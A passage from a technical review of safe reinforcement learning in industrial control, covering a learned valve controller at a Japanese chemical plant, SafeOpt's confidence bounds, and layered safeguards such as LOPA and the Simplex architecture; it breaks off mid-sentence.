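Operators at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, went beyond shadow mode by entering a learned controller's valve settings into the control system by hand for six months. The controller then took over the valves in January 2022. This deployment is the best documented case of reinforcement learning in routine operation at a process plant, although nearly all the documents come from the company that sells the controller and the company that owns the plant.

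### Loops, operators and the shutdown system

Local loops handle most of the control in a process plant. In each loop, a sensor measures one quantity, such as the liquid level in a tank, and a controller moves one valve or pump to keep that quantity at its target. The controller is usually a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which adds up three terms based on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

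A distributed control system (DCS) runs the loops on controllers around the plant and connects them to screens in a control room. Some plants add advanced process control (APC), a program that uses a mathematical model to predict the plant's response and adjust the loops' targets. According to Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese company that supplied the DCS at Yokkaichi, PID loops work poorly when several disturbances occur at once, and APC works poorly during rapid vaporisation or large changes in raw materials. When rain suddenly cools a plant, experienced operators often switch off the automatic control and set the valves by hand.

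The emergency shutdown system is separate from the DCS and usually has its own sensors, logic and valves. It stops equipment when a reading crosses a dangerous limit, whatever the DCS and the operators are doing.

### Two valves on a distillation column

The Yokkaichi plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It belonged to JSR until April 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid level in the column has to stay close to a target because swings can spoil the product. The column runs on waste heat and steam, and using more waste heat reduces the plant's spending on steam.

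The plant's engineers had tried and failed to automate two of the valves with the DCS and APC. Operators adjusted these valves about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored Control Global article about a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials.

The learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), came from Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. They had already tried it on a training rig with three water tanks and on a simulated chemical plant. The Yokkaichi project began in August 2020 and went through four stages:

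1. Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, and the algorithm learned by trial and error there.
2. Engineers checked the controller against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then against live data. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they returned it to training.
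3. For six months, operators reviewed the recommendations and entered the ones they accepted into the DCS.
4. The companies let the controller set both valves directly, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms, interlocks and shutdown systems stayed active, and operators could stop the AI at any time.

The third stage was the first to test how the real column responded, and only to recommendations that an operator had accepted. In the fourth stage, the controller could for the first time make the kind of move that operators would have rejected.

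### When the simulator is wrong

Suppose a controller learns in simulation to remove 80% of any error in the level with each move, so that an error of 5% shrinks to 1%. If the real valve changes the level 2.6 times as much as the simulated one, the same move changes the level by 208% of the error. The level goes from 5% too high to 5.4% too low, then to 5.8% too high, and the swings keep growing. A mismatch this large is plausible, since the simulated and real gains on the Zurich grinding machine differed by a factor of about four.

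A simulator can also omit a hazard. The simulated water tank in *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023) could not overflow, although the real one could.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) warns that a controller can satisfy every constraint in theory and still violate some in service, partly because of such errors. The review also points out that it is easy to limit a controller's actions but hard to keep the resulting state of the system safe. At Yokkaichi, for example, the liquid level could drift out of its permitted range while both valves stayed within theirs.

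Six months of entering settings by hand protects well against growing swings, which operators would notice after a few moves. It protects less well against rare conditions, and it covers at most half a year's weather.

### Thirty-five days, then four years

The field trial ran continuously for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators making one adjustment every 15 minutes would have made about 3,400 adjustments in that time. Sakura reports no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. Yokogawa originally made the slightly looser claim that "basically, no human intervention was required".

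Yokogawa's interview with plant staff, *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports that operators phoned one of the staff several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. If there was no takeover, they must have left it running each time. The staff say they can simply stop the AI if things go wrong, yet these operators asked first. A count of takeovers leaves out the times when operators wanted to intervene but didn't, and it depends on how free they felt to intervene.

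After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for almost a year, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller kept operation stable, with no observed problems, as the outside temperature varied by about 40°C, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, the 40% is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it may not apply to all the steam in the column. As with Google's data centres, the comparison is with earlier operation, so differences in weather or raw materials may explain some of the saving.

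By 2026, according to Sakura, the controller had worked for more than four years without problems related to the model, but it may not have been the same controller throughout. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa presented it as a strength that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. But in the interview, the staff described a new version, revised by Yokogawa using data from the plant, that started in April 2022 after the shutdown. If so, most of the year's evidence comes from the new version, though the old one might have coped well too. The staff were also working on a further model to hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%.

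### What the companies don't publish

These accounts all omit how often the level left the 5% band, how often the rule-based limits cut back a command, how many times operators or interlocks stopped the AI after the first 35 days, and how much of the four years it was switched off. They also omit the limits themselves and the accuracy of the simulator. By contrast, the researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute listed 88 interlocks by configuration. Yokogawa has a product to sell, and a plant owner has good reasons to keep operating data private.

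Without the missing counts, readers of the public record can't tell a controller that never comes near a limit from one that needs correcting every hour. Neither would cause a takeover or spoil any product, but the second would be dangerous at a plant with looser limits.

The 35 days without a takeover are weak evidence by themselves. Even if operators had to take over once every 12 days on average, about one 35-day run in twenty would have no takeovers. Four years without a takeover would be much stronger evidence, and would put the average time between takeovers above 16 months with 95% confidence. But Sakura's claim covers only problems related to the model, which may exclude faulty sensors, stuck valves and precautionary stops.

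The most persuasive evidence is that ENEOS Materials has kept using the controller, even though the company pays for any spoiled product or unplanned shutdown and could have gone back to manual control on any day. This is stronger evidence than the staff's statement that the controller is 100% reliable, but it supports only the conclusion that this controller works well enough within its current limits and under its current supervision. Sakura himself says that the AI was never the only safety barrier. Companies rarely announce the projects they abandon, so the number of similar projects that failed is unknown.

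The case also provides little evidence about learning on a live machine. The published accounts describe trial and error only in the simulator, followed by revisions between versions. If those accounts are complete, the algorithm never experimented on the column itself, whereas BCOOLER experimented in about 5% of its decisions in occupied buildings.

### From one column to a standard product

On 28 October 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger installation at the Fadhili gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Several FKDPP controllers there jointly run acid gas removal, in which a liquid containing amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Heat from steam then drives these gases out of the liquid so that the plant can reuse it.

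The preparation resembled that at Yokkaichi. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes training the controllers in a simulator, checking their reliability and then connecting them to the existing control system and its safety functions. Yokogawa introduced the controllers in three phases, section by section, until they ran the core of the process. Cook (2025) reports that the plant has since used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, with less manual intervention. These are early figures. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time, and no results from it appear to be public as of December 2026.

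Controllers that are each stable alone can also make each other oscillate when they run together, a problem that a single column with one controller does not have. If one controller changes the flow of amine, it changes the conditions that the others respond to, so engineers have to test them together.

In November 2026, the technology became part of CENTUM, Yokogawa's main control system. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release, announces a version with built-in AI functions, on sale from 19 November. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a French digest written by AI agents, adds that the learned controller runs inside the same field controllers as the PID loops and that operators can follow it on their usual screens. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, but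 there seems to be no public figure for how many use learned control. The controller is easier to install as a standard function, but each plant still needs its own simulator and period of checking.

### Learning the gains of a tank controller

Academic trials on pilot equipment are much smaller, but their authors publish far more detail. Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, worked on a two-tank rig in a Honeywell laboratory in Canada. Water drained from an upper tank into a lower one, and a pump sent it back up. One PID controller compared the upper tank's level with its target and requested a flow, and a second one set the pump speed to deliver that flow. The learner adjusted only the first controller, which works like this:

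change in requested flow = kp × (change in error) + ki × (error × time step) − kd × (change in the level's rate of change)

A fourth adjustable number stops the controller from building up ever larger requests when the pump is already at its limit. The learner could change only these four numbers. A neural network learned from the recorded data to predict the long-run penalty for each request. The penalty at each step was the size of the error plus 0.1 times the square of the change in the request. The program then shifted the four numbers in the direction that lowered the predicted penalty.

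The researchers did no training in simulation. They changed the target level about every four minutes, and all the runs reached their best performance in less than 40 minutes. The table compares the average of three runs with a standard tuning formula (SIMC) and Honeywell's own automatic tuner:

| Method | Accumulated error | Overshoot | Settling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 39 | 6.4% | 127 s |
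| SIMC formula | 48 | 7.8% | 215 s |
| Accutune III | 54 | 9.1% | 160 s |

Honeywell's tuner took only about ten minutes. The comparison somewhat favours the learner, because neither the tuner nor the formula is designed to minimise the objective function that the learner was given.

### What changing only the gains prevents

At Yokkaichi, the learned controller sets the valve positions directly. On the tank rig, the PID controller calculates every request from the measured error. The program keeps all the gains positive, so the controller generally pumps more water when the level is too low and less when it is too high. A bad prediction by the learner's neural network therefore cannot by itself make the controller keep filling a full tank. If the learning program crashes, the PID controller keeps running with its last gains. An engineer can read four numbers and judge whether they look sensible.

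The rig also had backup gains that the researchers knew to be stable. If the level followed its target too poorly, the software switched to them so that the next trial would start from a steady state. At Yokkaichi, a person is the backup for these two valves. That person may be out of practice after four years of automatic operation, and ENEOS Materials already counts the retirement of experienced staff among its problems.

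Positive gains can still be dangerous if they are too high. A rough calculation from the researchers' model of the rig suggests that swings would start to grow at a kp of about 14, if ki stays at a sixtieth of kp, as it was at the start. The runs began with kp at 2 and 4, well below that level, but requiring positive gains would not have stopped the learner from reaching it. The pump's limits would eventually have capped the swings, but the tank could still have overflowed.

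The choice of objective function also affects overshoot. In further robustness tests on the rig, controllers with gains learned from an objective based on squared errors overshot by 23% and 48% on average, compared with 7 to 11% for the objective in the main experiments. No choice of gains protects against a faulty level sensor or an unsafe target, because the PID controller will still steer towards the wrong level.

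*Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a supervisor that can intervene during a trial. It keeps a running total of the cost function and restores baseline gains when the total exceeds a chosen multiple of a benchmark. This shortens a bad trial, but a sudden spike can cross a physical limit before the total is high enough to trigger the supervisor. A separate limit on the level itself would trigger sooner.

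Lawrence and colleagues leave open what an engineer should do when the learner fails to learn. The engineer then has to change its settings and try again on the real equipment. That is tolerable with a tank of water but much less so with a column full of butadiene. They suggest training first on historical data or on a range of similar systems, and a follow-up, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers* (2022), does this with simulated systems. This spares the equipment from early mistakes, but how well the tuner works then depends on how closely the simulated systems resemble the real one.

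## Which assumptions failed, and why the guarantees depend on them

The safety of training in a simulator depends on the simulator's accuracy, and tuning on the machine itself also depends on assumptions. This table groups the failures from the earlier sections by the assumption that did not hold. Some were deliberate tests, and in one case engineers relied on the assumption instead of a learner.

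| Assumption | Case | What happened | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Munich race car | Wrong model settings led to violations | No public account |
| Smoothness | Positioning stage with a table of stored gains (no learner) | Gains interpolated between safe ones made the stage unstable | Automatic emergency stop |
| Smoothness or noise | Proton accelerator at full current | One of three safe runs stopped the beam | Interlock |
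| Equal noise everywhere | Positioning stage | Noise varied with the gains, but no violation followed | Ten repeats of each move |
| Unchanging plant | Crazyflie drone, altered on purpose | The drone crashed in 2 of 10 runs with each form of ordinary SafeOpt | ETSO's alarm, in the runs that used it |
| Unchanging plant | Rotary drive, with the condition hidden on purpose | Some trials broke a limit, mostly on tracking error | The readings, after the trial |
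| Complete constraints | AR.Drone | The drone flew violently within its only limit and crashed | The researchers, after the crash |
| Consistent constraints | Trane cooling plants | Some conditions left no permitted action | Automatic return to the old rules |
| Truthful measurements | Opel on the test track | The optimizer received false readings | The car's logs, after the drives |
| Truthful measurements | Trane cooling plants | Temperature sensors drifted | Plots of one sensor against another |
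| Safe starting point | All cases | No reported failure | Untested |
| Norm bound | SafeOpt-type cases | Nobody knows whether it held | Untested |

Many of these failures would have happened even with a larger confidence multiplier β. A larger β widens the interval around a prediction, which helps only if the model includes the dangerous quantity and the readings are correct and still current. The AR.Drone's model, for example, did not include its rotation rate. A larger β might have helped at the accelerator, where it was only 1, and perhaps on the race car.

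Apart from ETSO's alarm, nothing in the right-hand column came from the learner's own model. A Gaussian process with fixed settings calculates its standard deviation from where the trials were, not from the measured values. A reading far from its prediction therefore shifts the prediction but doesn't widen the interval. A separate check has to compare predictions with measurements, as ETSO's does after every round.

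The assumption of a safe starting point was rarely tested because people nearly always began with settings they already trusted. On the grinding machine, a starting point taken from the simulator could have failed on the first trial. Several other assumptions went untested, including the slopes the engineers chose for the Opel and the requirement that ETSO's backup controller be stable after every possible change. A run without violations doesn't confirm any of these assumptions, as the Opel's false readings showed.

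### The formula for β

SafeOpt's guarantee covers a whole run only if β is large enough. The current form of the requirement follows from a bound that Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, prove and trace back to a largely overlooked doctoral thesis:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

- B is the RKHS norm bound and δ the acceptable failure probability, as in the first section.
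- R is the size of the measurement noise, and λ is the noise variance that the model assumes.
- K is a square table of the kernel's values for every pair of settings tried so far, and I is the identity matrix of the same size. The determinant, det, grows as the trials spread out.

(The 2024 paper by Fiedler and colleagues prints a version that counts the determinant term twice. This makes β slightly too large, so the slip is on the safe side.)

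Earlier formulas used the information measure γ, which is hard to calculate. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved the version that Berkenkamp and colleagues later adopted. It applies only if the model assumes a noise variance of at least 1, which makes the assumed noise at least as large as the signal when the prior variance is also 1. The multipliers of 2.5 and 11.5 in the first section depend on the same condition.

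Suppose instead that the noise is 0.1, the model assumes the matching variance of 0.01, and δ is 5%. The second term is then 3.3 after one trial. After ten trials, it is 3.6 if they all used the same setting and 7.2 if their settings were far apart. β is this term plus B. With matched noise, the formula can't produce β = 2 for any B, because the part that depends on δ already contributes 2.4.

An engineer can calculate everything in the second term from the trials and the sensor's specifications. That leaves B.

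### What the norm measures

The kernel builds functions by adding up bumps of a fixed shape. If bump i has its centre at xᵢ and height αᵢ, the norm of the resulting function f is given by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where k is the kernel. With a prior variance of 1, a single bump of height 1 has a norm of 1, and ten such bumps far apart have a norm of √10, or about 3.2. The norm therefore adds up behaviour over the entire permitted range, including regions that the machine should never enter.

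Those regions can make up most of the total. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its error by a constant at every step. After 100,000 steps, the error is close to zero if the constant is 0.9999 and about 22,000 times its original size if the constant is 1.0001. A tiny change in a gain near the stability limit can therefore change the result enormously, which makes the norm very large.

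The norm also depends on the kernel. In the first section's worked example, a noise-free trial gave g = −0.8 at the starting point, and the real machine crossed its limit (g = 0) at a distance of 0.1. Any function that passes through both points has a norm of at least

0.8/√(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two settings. With a length-scale of 0.2, this minimum is 1.7, so an engineer who assumes B = 2 may be right. With a length-scale of 0.5, it is 4.0, and the same assumption is false. The two engineers have the same machine and enter the same number.

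Measurements can show that B is too small, as here, but never that it is large enough, because another reading can only raise the minimum. In this example, the reading that exposes the mistake comes from a machine already at its limit.

### Why nobody can derive the bound

Engineers know facts such as how fast overshoot rises with a gain, where a machine resonates and when its motors saturate. To calculate B, they would have to convert these facts into an upper limit on the sum above. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that allows this conversion. Some approximate the norm from the function's values at a limited number of points, but they need exact values and give only lower limits. Others express it as a kind of energy that penalises rapid variation, which makes the norm easier to picture but does not give a number for it.

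Engineers also can't find the bound by trial and error on the machine, since SafeOpt is meant for cases where even one violation is unacceptable. A very large guess can fail too. In an example from Tokmak and colleagues, B is five times the true norm and the algorithm can't certify any setting. It is also hard to tell whether a guess is large when nobody knows the typical size of the norm for, say, a drone's tracking error.

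Most users have therefore skipped the formula and fixed β, for example at 3 on Baumann and colleagues' pendulum and at 4 in an early version of GoSafeOpt. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, attribute this habit to theoretical bounds that were too wide to be useful and hard to evaluate. They offer a bound that a computer can evaluate directly, though it still needs B. They add that nobody has a principled way to derive a constant β from a machine's physical properties.

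People probably also choose 2 and 3 because these values are familiar from the normal distribution, where about 95% of outcomes lie within two standard deviations of the mean and 99.7% within three. These percentages apply only if the machine's behaviour is a random draw from the Gaussian process, whereas an engineer is tuning one particular machine.

### Ten thousand runs per function

Fiedler and colleagues tested the habit of setting the multiplier β to 2 on 100 randomly generated functions, each with a norm of 10. They gave the model the correct kernel and length-scale, so only the multiplier could be wrong. For each function, they generated 10,000 noisy data sets and checked whether the function stayed inside the model's interval. On average, it left the interval for 2,727 of them.

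The standard deviation between functions was 3,882, close to the largest possible for that average, so most functions must have broken the bound either almost always or almost never. One reason may be that the researchers describe taking readings at inputs between 0 and 1 but checking the bound at inputs from −2 to 2. Far from any reading, the bound is 0 ± 2, which a function with a norm of 10 can easily exceed. SafeOpt would not test inputs that far away, so this average overstates the danger of an actual search.

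They then ran SafeOpt itself, again 10,000 times per function with 20 trials in each run:

| Setting | Search never started | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Same, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| Norm bound of 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| Norm bound of 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| Norm bound of 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 77% |

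(Performance is the share of the possible improvement over the safety threshold.)

On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs had unsafe trials with β = 2, and 1,338 did with a norm bound of 2.5. With the correct bound, none did, but nearly a third of the searches never got started. If the noise settings that Fiedler and colleagues list for their main comparison also apply here, a bound of 2.5 gives a multiplier that starts at about 2.9, so the runs with that bound are also a rough test of β = 3. They were safer on average than the runs with β = 2, despite the failures on the worst function.

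Runs can be unsafe even when B is correct if the length-scale is wrong. When the model's length-scale was four times too long, roughly a tenth of the runs were unsafe even with a norm bound of 10. (The paper gives 12.57% for all runs and 9.43% for the worst function, which can't both be right because an average cannot exceed the worst case.) The functions had a norm of 10 under the kernel that generated them, but not under the model's smoother kernel.

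### Caution that has worked

Fixed multipliers have nevertheless worked on many machines, including most of those in the earlier sections. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge this but think SafeOpt-type algorithms with a fixed β yield "cautious" behaviour and do not enforce hard limits.

One plausible reason the caution works is that engineers who can't judge a norm can often judge a safe set, as the experts at the Paul Scherrer Institute did when they looked at the green stretches on their plots. If engineers shorten the length-scale until the safe set looks reasonable, they may reach a combination for which the implied norm bound holds, though they couldn't know that it does. The random functions may also be a harsher test than most machines. Fiedler and colleagues note that one of their two methods of generating functions produces bumpier ones, and they used that method for their first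 demonstrations of the problem.

They also have a good answer to this defence, which is that finding a suitable β by running the machine and watching for violations is itself unsafe. A fixed multiplier seems reasonable where an interlock limits the damage or a failure would do little harm, but it is much harder to justify where the safe set is the only protection.

### What a few dozen clean trials can show

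A long list of successful studies is weaker support for fixed multipliers than it appears. Suppose that each trial has the same probability p of a violation and that the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a violation, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is therefore about 3/n. This is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, and the true rate may be lower, or even zero.

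The violation rate could still be as high as about 10% after the AR.Drone's first 30 trials, and 2% after the robot arm's 150. Showing that violations happen in fewer than one trial in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a violation, far more than any hardware tuning run described here.

Even these limits are optimistic, because the trials are not independent. SafeOpt's riskiest trials tend to come early, while it expands the safe set. Later, it repeatedly samples a small region of good settings, and twenty late trials there provide little information about the risk at the edge of the safe set. Repeated runs on one machine also share the same length-scale, β and starting point, so three runs are closer to one test of those choices than to three.

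Someone who wants to use the method on a different machine should count machines instead of trials. The results for random functions show how much this matters, with unsafe runs at 4% on average and 29% on the worst function. One success on one machine leaves the upper limit for the next at 95%. (The shortcut 3/n works only for larger n.)

A rate like the one in those simulations could also go unnoticed in the literature. If each of the 16 hardware studies with safe exploration in the review by Stenger and colleagues had been a single run with a 4% chance of a violation, there would have been about a 50% chance of seeing no violations at all. Researchers are also more likely to publish a run that worked.

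### Estimating the bound from data

Since nobody can derive B, several researchers have tried to estimate it from the trials. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, proposed an early method, and the 2025 paper by Tokmak and colleagues improves on it and adds a proof that the resulting search is safe. The newer method recalculates B after every trial:

1. It generates 1,000 random functions from the kernel, all of which agree with the readings so far to within the noise.
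2. It calculates the norm of each function and sorts them by size.
3. It discards the largest norms as outliers, nearly 80 of them with the settings in the paper, and uses the largest one left as B.
4. If a neural network trained on artificial examples predicts a higher norm, the method uses that instead. The proof does not depend on this step.

As readings accumulate, the random functions can vary less, and the estimate usually gets tighter. The algorithm also calculates separate norms for small regions around the trials, so that abrupt changes far away don't slow the search.

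The estimate was too low for two of 200 artificial test functions. In another simulation, the method stayed safe and found the best setting, while SafeOpt made unsafe trials when B was too small and missed the best setting when B was too large. On a real Furuta pendulum, the method tuned two gains in 30 iterations without a violation. By the 3/n rule, the true violation rate per iteration could still be as high as about 10%.

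The proof replaces the known bound with the assumption that the norm of the real function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. A real machine's function is not drawn from the random generator, though, and Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody has access to the true distribution.

The engineer therefore has to guess the generator's settings instead of B. On the full range, the generator adds up about 500 bumps with heights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. By a rough calculation, such a function has a norm of about √(500/3), or 13, before any readings constrain it. Doubling the range of heights would double the norm. The 200 test functions had norms between 1 and 10, which the generator covers easily, so the test can't show what happens on a machine whose function has a norm of 50. The kernel and length-scale still have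 to be right.

With the paper's settings, the guarantee is that, with 99% confidence, the probability of an entirely safe run is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%, which is weaker than "safe with high probability" might suggest. The paper's printed formula for β also matches the one above only if the model assumes a noise variance of σ, but the paper's Gaussian process uses σ². With σ = 0.01, the printed noise term is 0.4 after one trial, whereas the formula above gives 4.3. If the experiments used the printed version, their intervals were narrower than the proof requires.

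Researchers are still working on how to estimate the norm. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) checks an error bound that uses an estimated norm, but its example has 50 data points, which is more than many of the tuning runs on real machines had. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) derives intervals for several kinds of noise, but its safety argument still uses the norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* proves safety for each trial separately, starting from settings already known to be safe.

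Other recent algorithms still take B as known. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) needs a bound that is valid for every agent in every iteration. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) needs one for each component of the system's dynamics. It explains that no one can certify a controller as safe without some assumption about how the system behaves. The Lipschitz rule used on the Opel doesn't need B, but Tokmak and colleagues object that its slope and noise limit are also unknown, and that the slope is about as hard to estimate as the norm.

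## How operators layered safeguards around the learner

Nobody can confirm every assumption behind a safe learner before it runs, so in most of the cases operators added protections meant to work even if an assumption failed. Two engineering fields help in judging these protections. Process-safety analysts estimate how much each one reduces risk and check whether several could fail together. Software engineers have worked out how a simple controller can overrule a complicated one.

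### Counting layers of protection

Chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. It is one of the methods described alongside IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants. In *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, Frederickson (2002) reproduces a draft annex of the standard with a worked example. High pressure in a batch reactor could burst a plastic column and release flammable vapour. The analysts assume that the cooling water fails once every ten years, then give each safeguard a probability of failing when the plant needs it:

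- Rules for electrical equipment leave a 1 in 10 chance of an ignition source.
- The control loop that shuts off the steam fails 1 time in 10.
- The operator fails to respond to the low-flow alarm 1 time in 10.
- Restricted access leaves a 1 in 10 chance that someone is nearby.
- The relief valve fails 1 time in 100.

Multiplying all of these gives 10⁻⁷ per year, or one harmful fire in ten million years.

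The second possible cause is a failure of the steam control loop. The loop can't protect against its own failure, so its factor drops out and the result is ten times worse. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, gives the general rule that a layer's effectiveness must not depend on the event that starts the accident.

Under this rule, the learner's safe set can't count as a layer against accidents that start with a dangerous choice by the learner, because the safe set comes from the same model that produced the choice. A good safe set makes dangerous choices rarer, but it can't prevent the accident once the learner has made one.

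To count as a layer, a safeguard must also reduce the risk at least tenfold, target the specific hazard, work dependably and allow regular tests. Independence is the strictest requirement. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom helped to create the method, explain in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that two loops in the same control system count separately only if they have separate sensors, input cards, processors, output cards and valves. A work team likewise counts only once per scenario, so an expert watching the plots at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) and a colleague ready to stop the run would be one layer at most.

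Risk estimates for layered safeguards also need caution. When several companies checked their relief valves, the valves themselves failed in 0.1 to 2% of cases, but someone had left a nearby shut-off valve closed in 1 to 4%. The draft annex adds another shutdown function, which brings its estimate to one accident in a billion years. Bridges and his co-authors consider any calculated risk below one in 10,000 per year meaningless, because the same people operate and maintain all the layers. They point to nuclear power, where licensing studies predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years, while the public record shows five in about 9,000. The observed rate is about 600 times the predicted one, though the comparison is rough because it sets licensing studies against reactors of many designs worldwide.

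### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

LOPA helps people decide how many safeguards they need, and the Simplex architecture is a way to build one of them. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe Simplex in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They wanted to let factories update control software without stopping production. In one anecdote, a line manager refused a proven improvement because the last attempt to change the code had shut the process down.

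*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists three components: a high-performance but untrusted controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Sha and his co-authors demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum. They invited the audience to insert any bugs they liked into the control software while it ran, and they report that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

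In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) uses sorting to explain the principle. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to verify, but it is easy to check that a list is in order. If the fast program is late or its output is wrong, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead.

A monitor often can't tell whether a command to a machine is correct, but it can check whether the command would leave the machine in a state from which a simpler controller can recover. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. According to Sha, the aircraft should stay within the range that the simpler one can handle.

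The monitor therefore has to act well before the machine reaches a limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. For a car at speed v with braking deceleration a and a delay t before the brakes act, the distance it needs is

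v²/(2a) + v·t

At 15 m/s, with a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the stopping distance is 25.5 m, including 3 m traveled during the delay. A monitor that waits until an obstacle is 20 m away will brake too late, even if the brakes work perfectly. In the three-computer version of Simplex, another computer takes over within two sampling periods of a detectable fault, so sampling every 0.1 seconds would produce a delay of up to 0.2 seconds.

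According to Sha, the arrangement works only if the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and the simple part runs on time and works correctly despite the faults engineers expect elsewhere.

The cooling plants that BCOOLER controlled came fairly close to this, because control could return to the old rules without relying on the learner. Nobody had formally verified those rules, but they had already run the plants. GoSafeOpt, the algorithm for robot arms, is further from it. Its backups are settings that the learner found itself, and it switches to them based on the same sensors and assumptions it uses to search. It is more flexible because nobody has to design a backup for every situation, but a wrong assumption can affect the learner, the monitor and the backup together.

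*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that it is hard to build a backup controller that engineers can prove safe, and proposes a design that stays safe even if that controller is faulty.

Designers also have to decide when the learner gets control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes traditional Simplex as leaving the backup in control permanently, and proposes a version that retrains the learner and then returns control to it. PSI's software interlock returned control to the reinforcement learner automatically, whereas BCOOLER, once disabled by people, had to be switched back on by a person. Returning control automatically saves time, but requiring a person to do it gives someone a reason to find out what went wrong.

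Extra copies of the same software can't replace a different, simpler controller. Sha and his co-authors note that replication doesn't protect against a design error, because every copy contains it. BCOOLER had a milder form of this problem because its ten neural networks were similar to one another.

### The safeguards compared

The table runs from the protections closest to the learner to those furthest out.

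| Safeguard | What it catches | When it acts | What it shares with the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | Settings far from normal operation | Before the trial | Nothing, if a separate system enforces it |
| Step limit | Large jumps away from tested settings | Before the trial | The learner's choice of best setting so far |
| Margin below the alarm level | Noise and small prediction errors | Before the trial | Model and sensors |
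| Learner's safe set | Settings predicted to break a limit | Before the trial | Model and sensors |
| Live display to an expert | Predictions that look implausible | Usually between trials | Model and sensors, but not the expert's own knowledge |
| Operator's switch | Anything a person notices in time | Seconds to minutes | Often the readings on the screen |
| Backup controller | A machine heading for a limit, or poor performance | Up to 50 checks a second on the pendulum, after each round on the Crazyflie | Usually sensors, sometimes the model |
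| Interlock | A reading beyond its limit | At PSI, before the software records the reading | The same detectors at PSI, usually separate sensors at process plants |

The first four safeguards act before the machine tries a setting, so they cause no downtime. Ranges and step limits are the crudest of them, but they don't depend on a correct prediction. They can also stop behaviour that nobody expected. At PSI, the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES took larger steps as it approached the best settings, because the losses there hardly changed and it spread its trials out. An operator would probably expect the steps to shrink at that stage.

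A range on each setting can't rule out a bad combination, though, such as two drive gains that are acceptable separately but not together. The safe set and the margin protect against such combinations, but only as well as the model predicts their effects. At PSI, Kirschner and colleagues scaled their constraints so that the model classifies a setting as unsafe until data suggest otherwise, which is a sensible default.

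The outer four safeguards can respond to what the machine does, so only they can help after a wrong prediction, if their sensors detect the problem in time to act.

### When two layers fail together

Suppose that a learner makes a dangerous choice in 1% of runs and that an interlock fails once in 1,000 demands. (Both figures are invented.) If the two are independent, harm follows in

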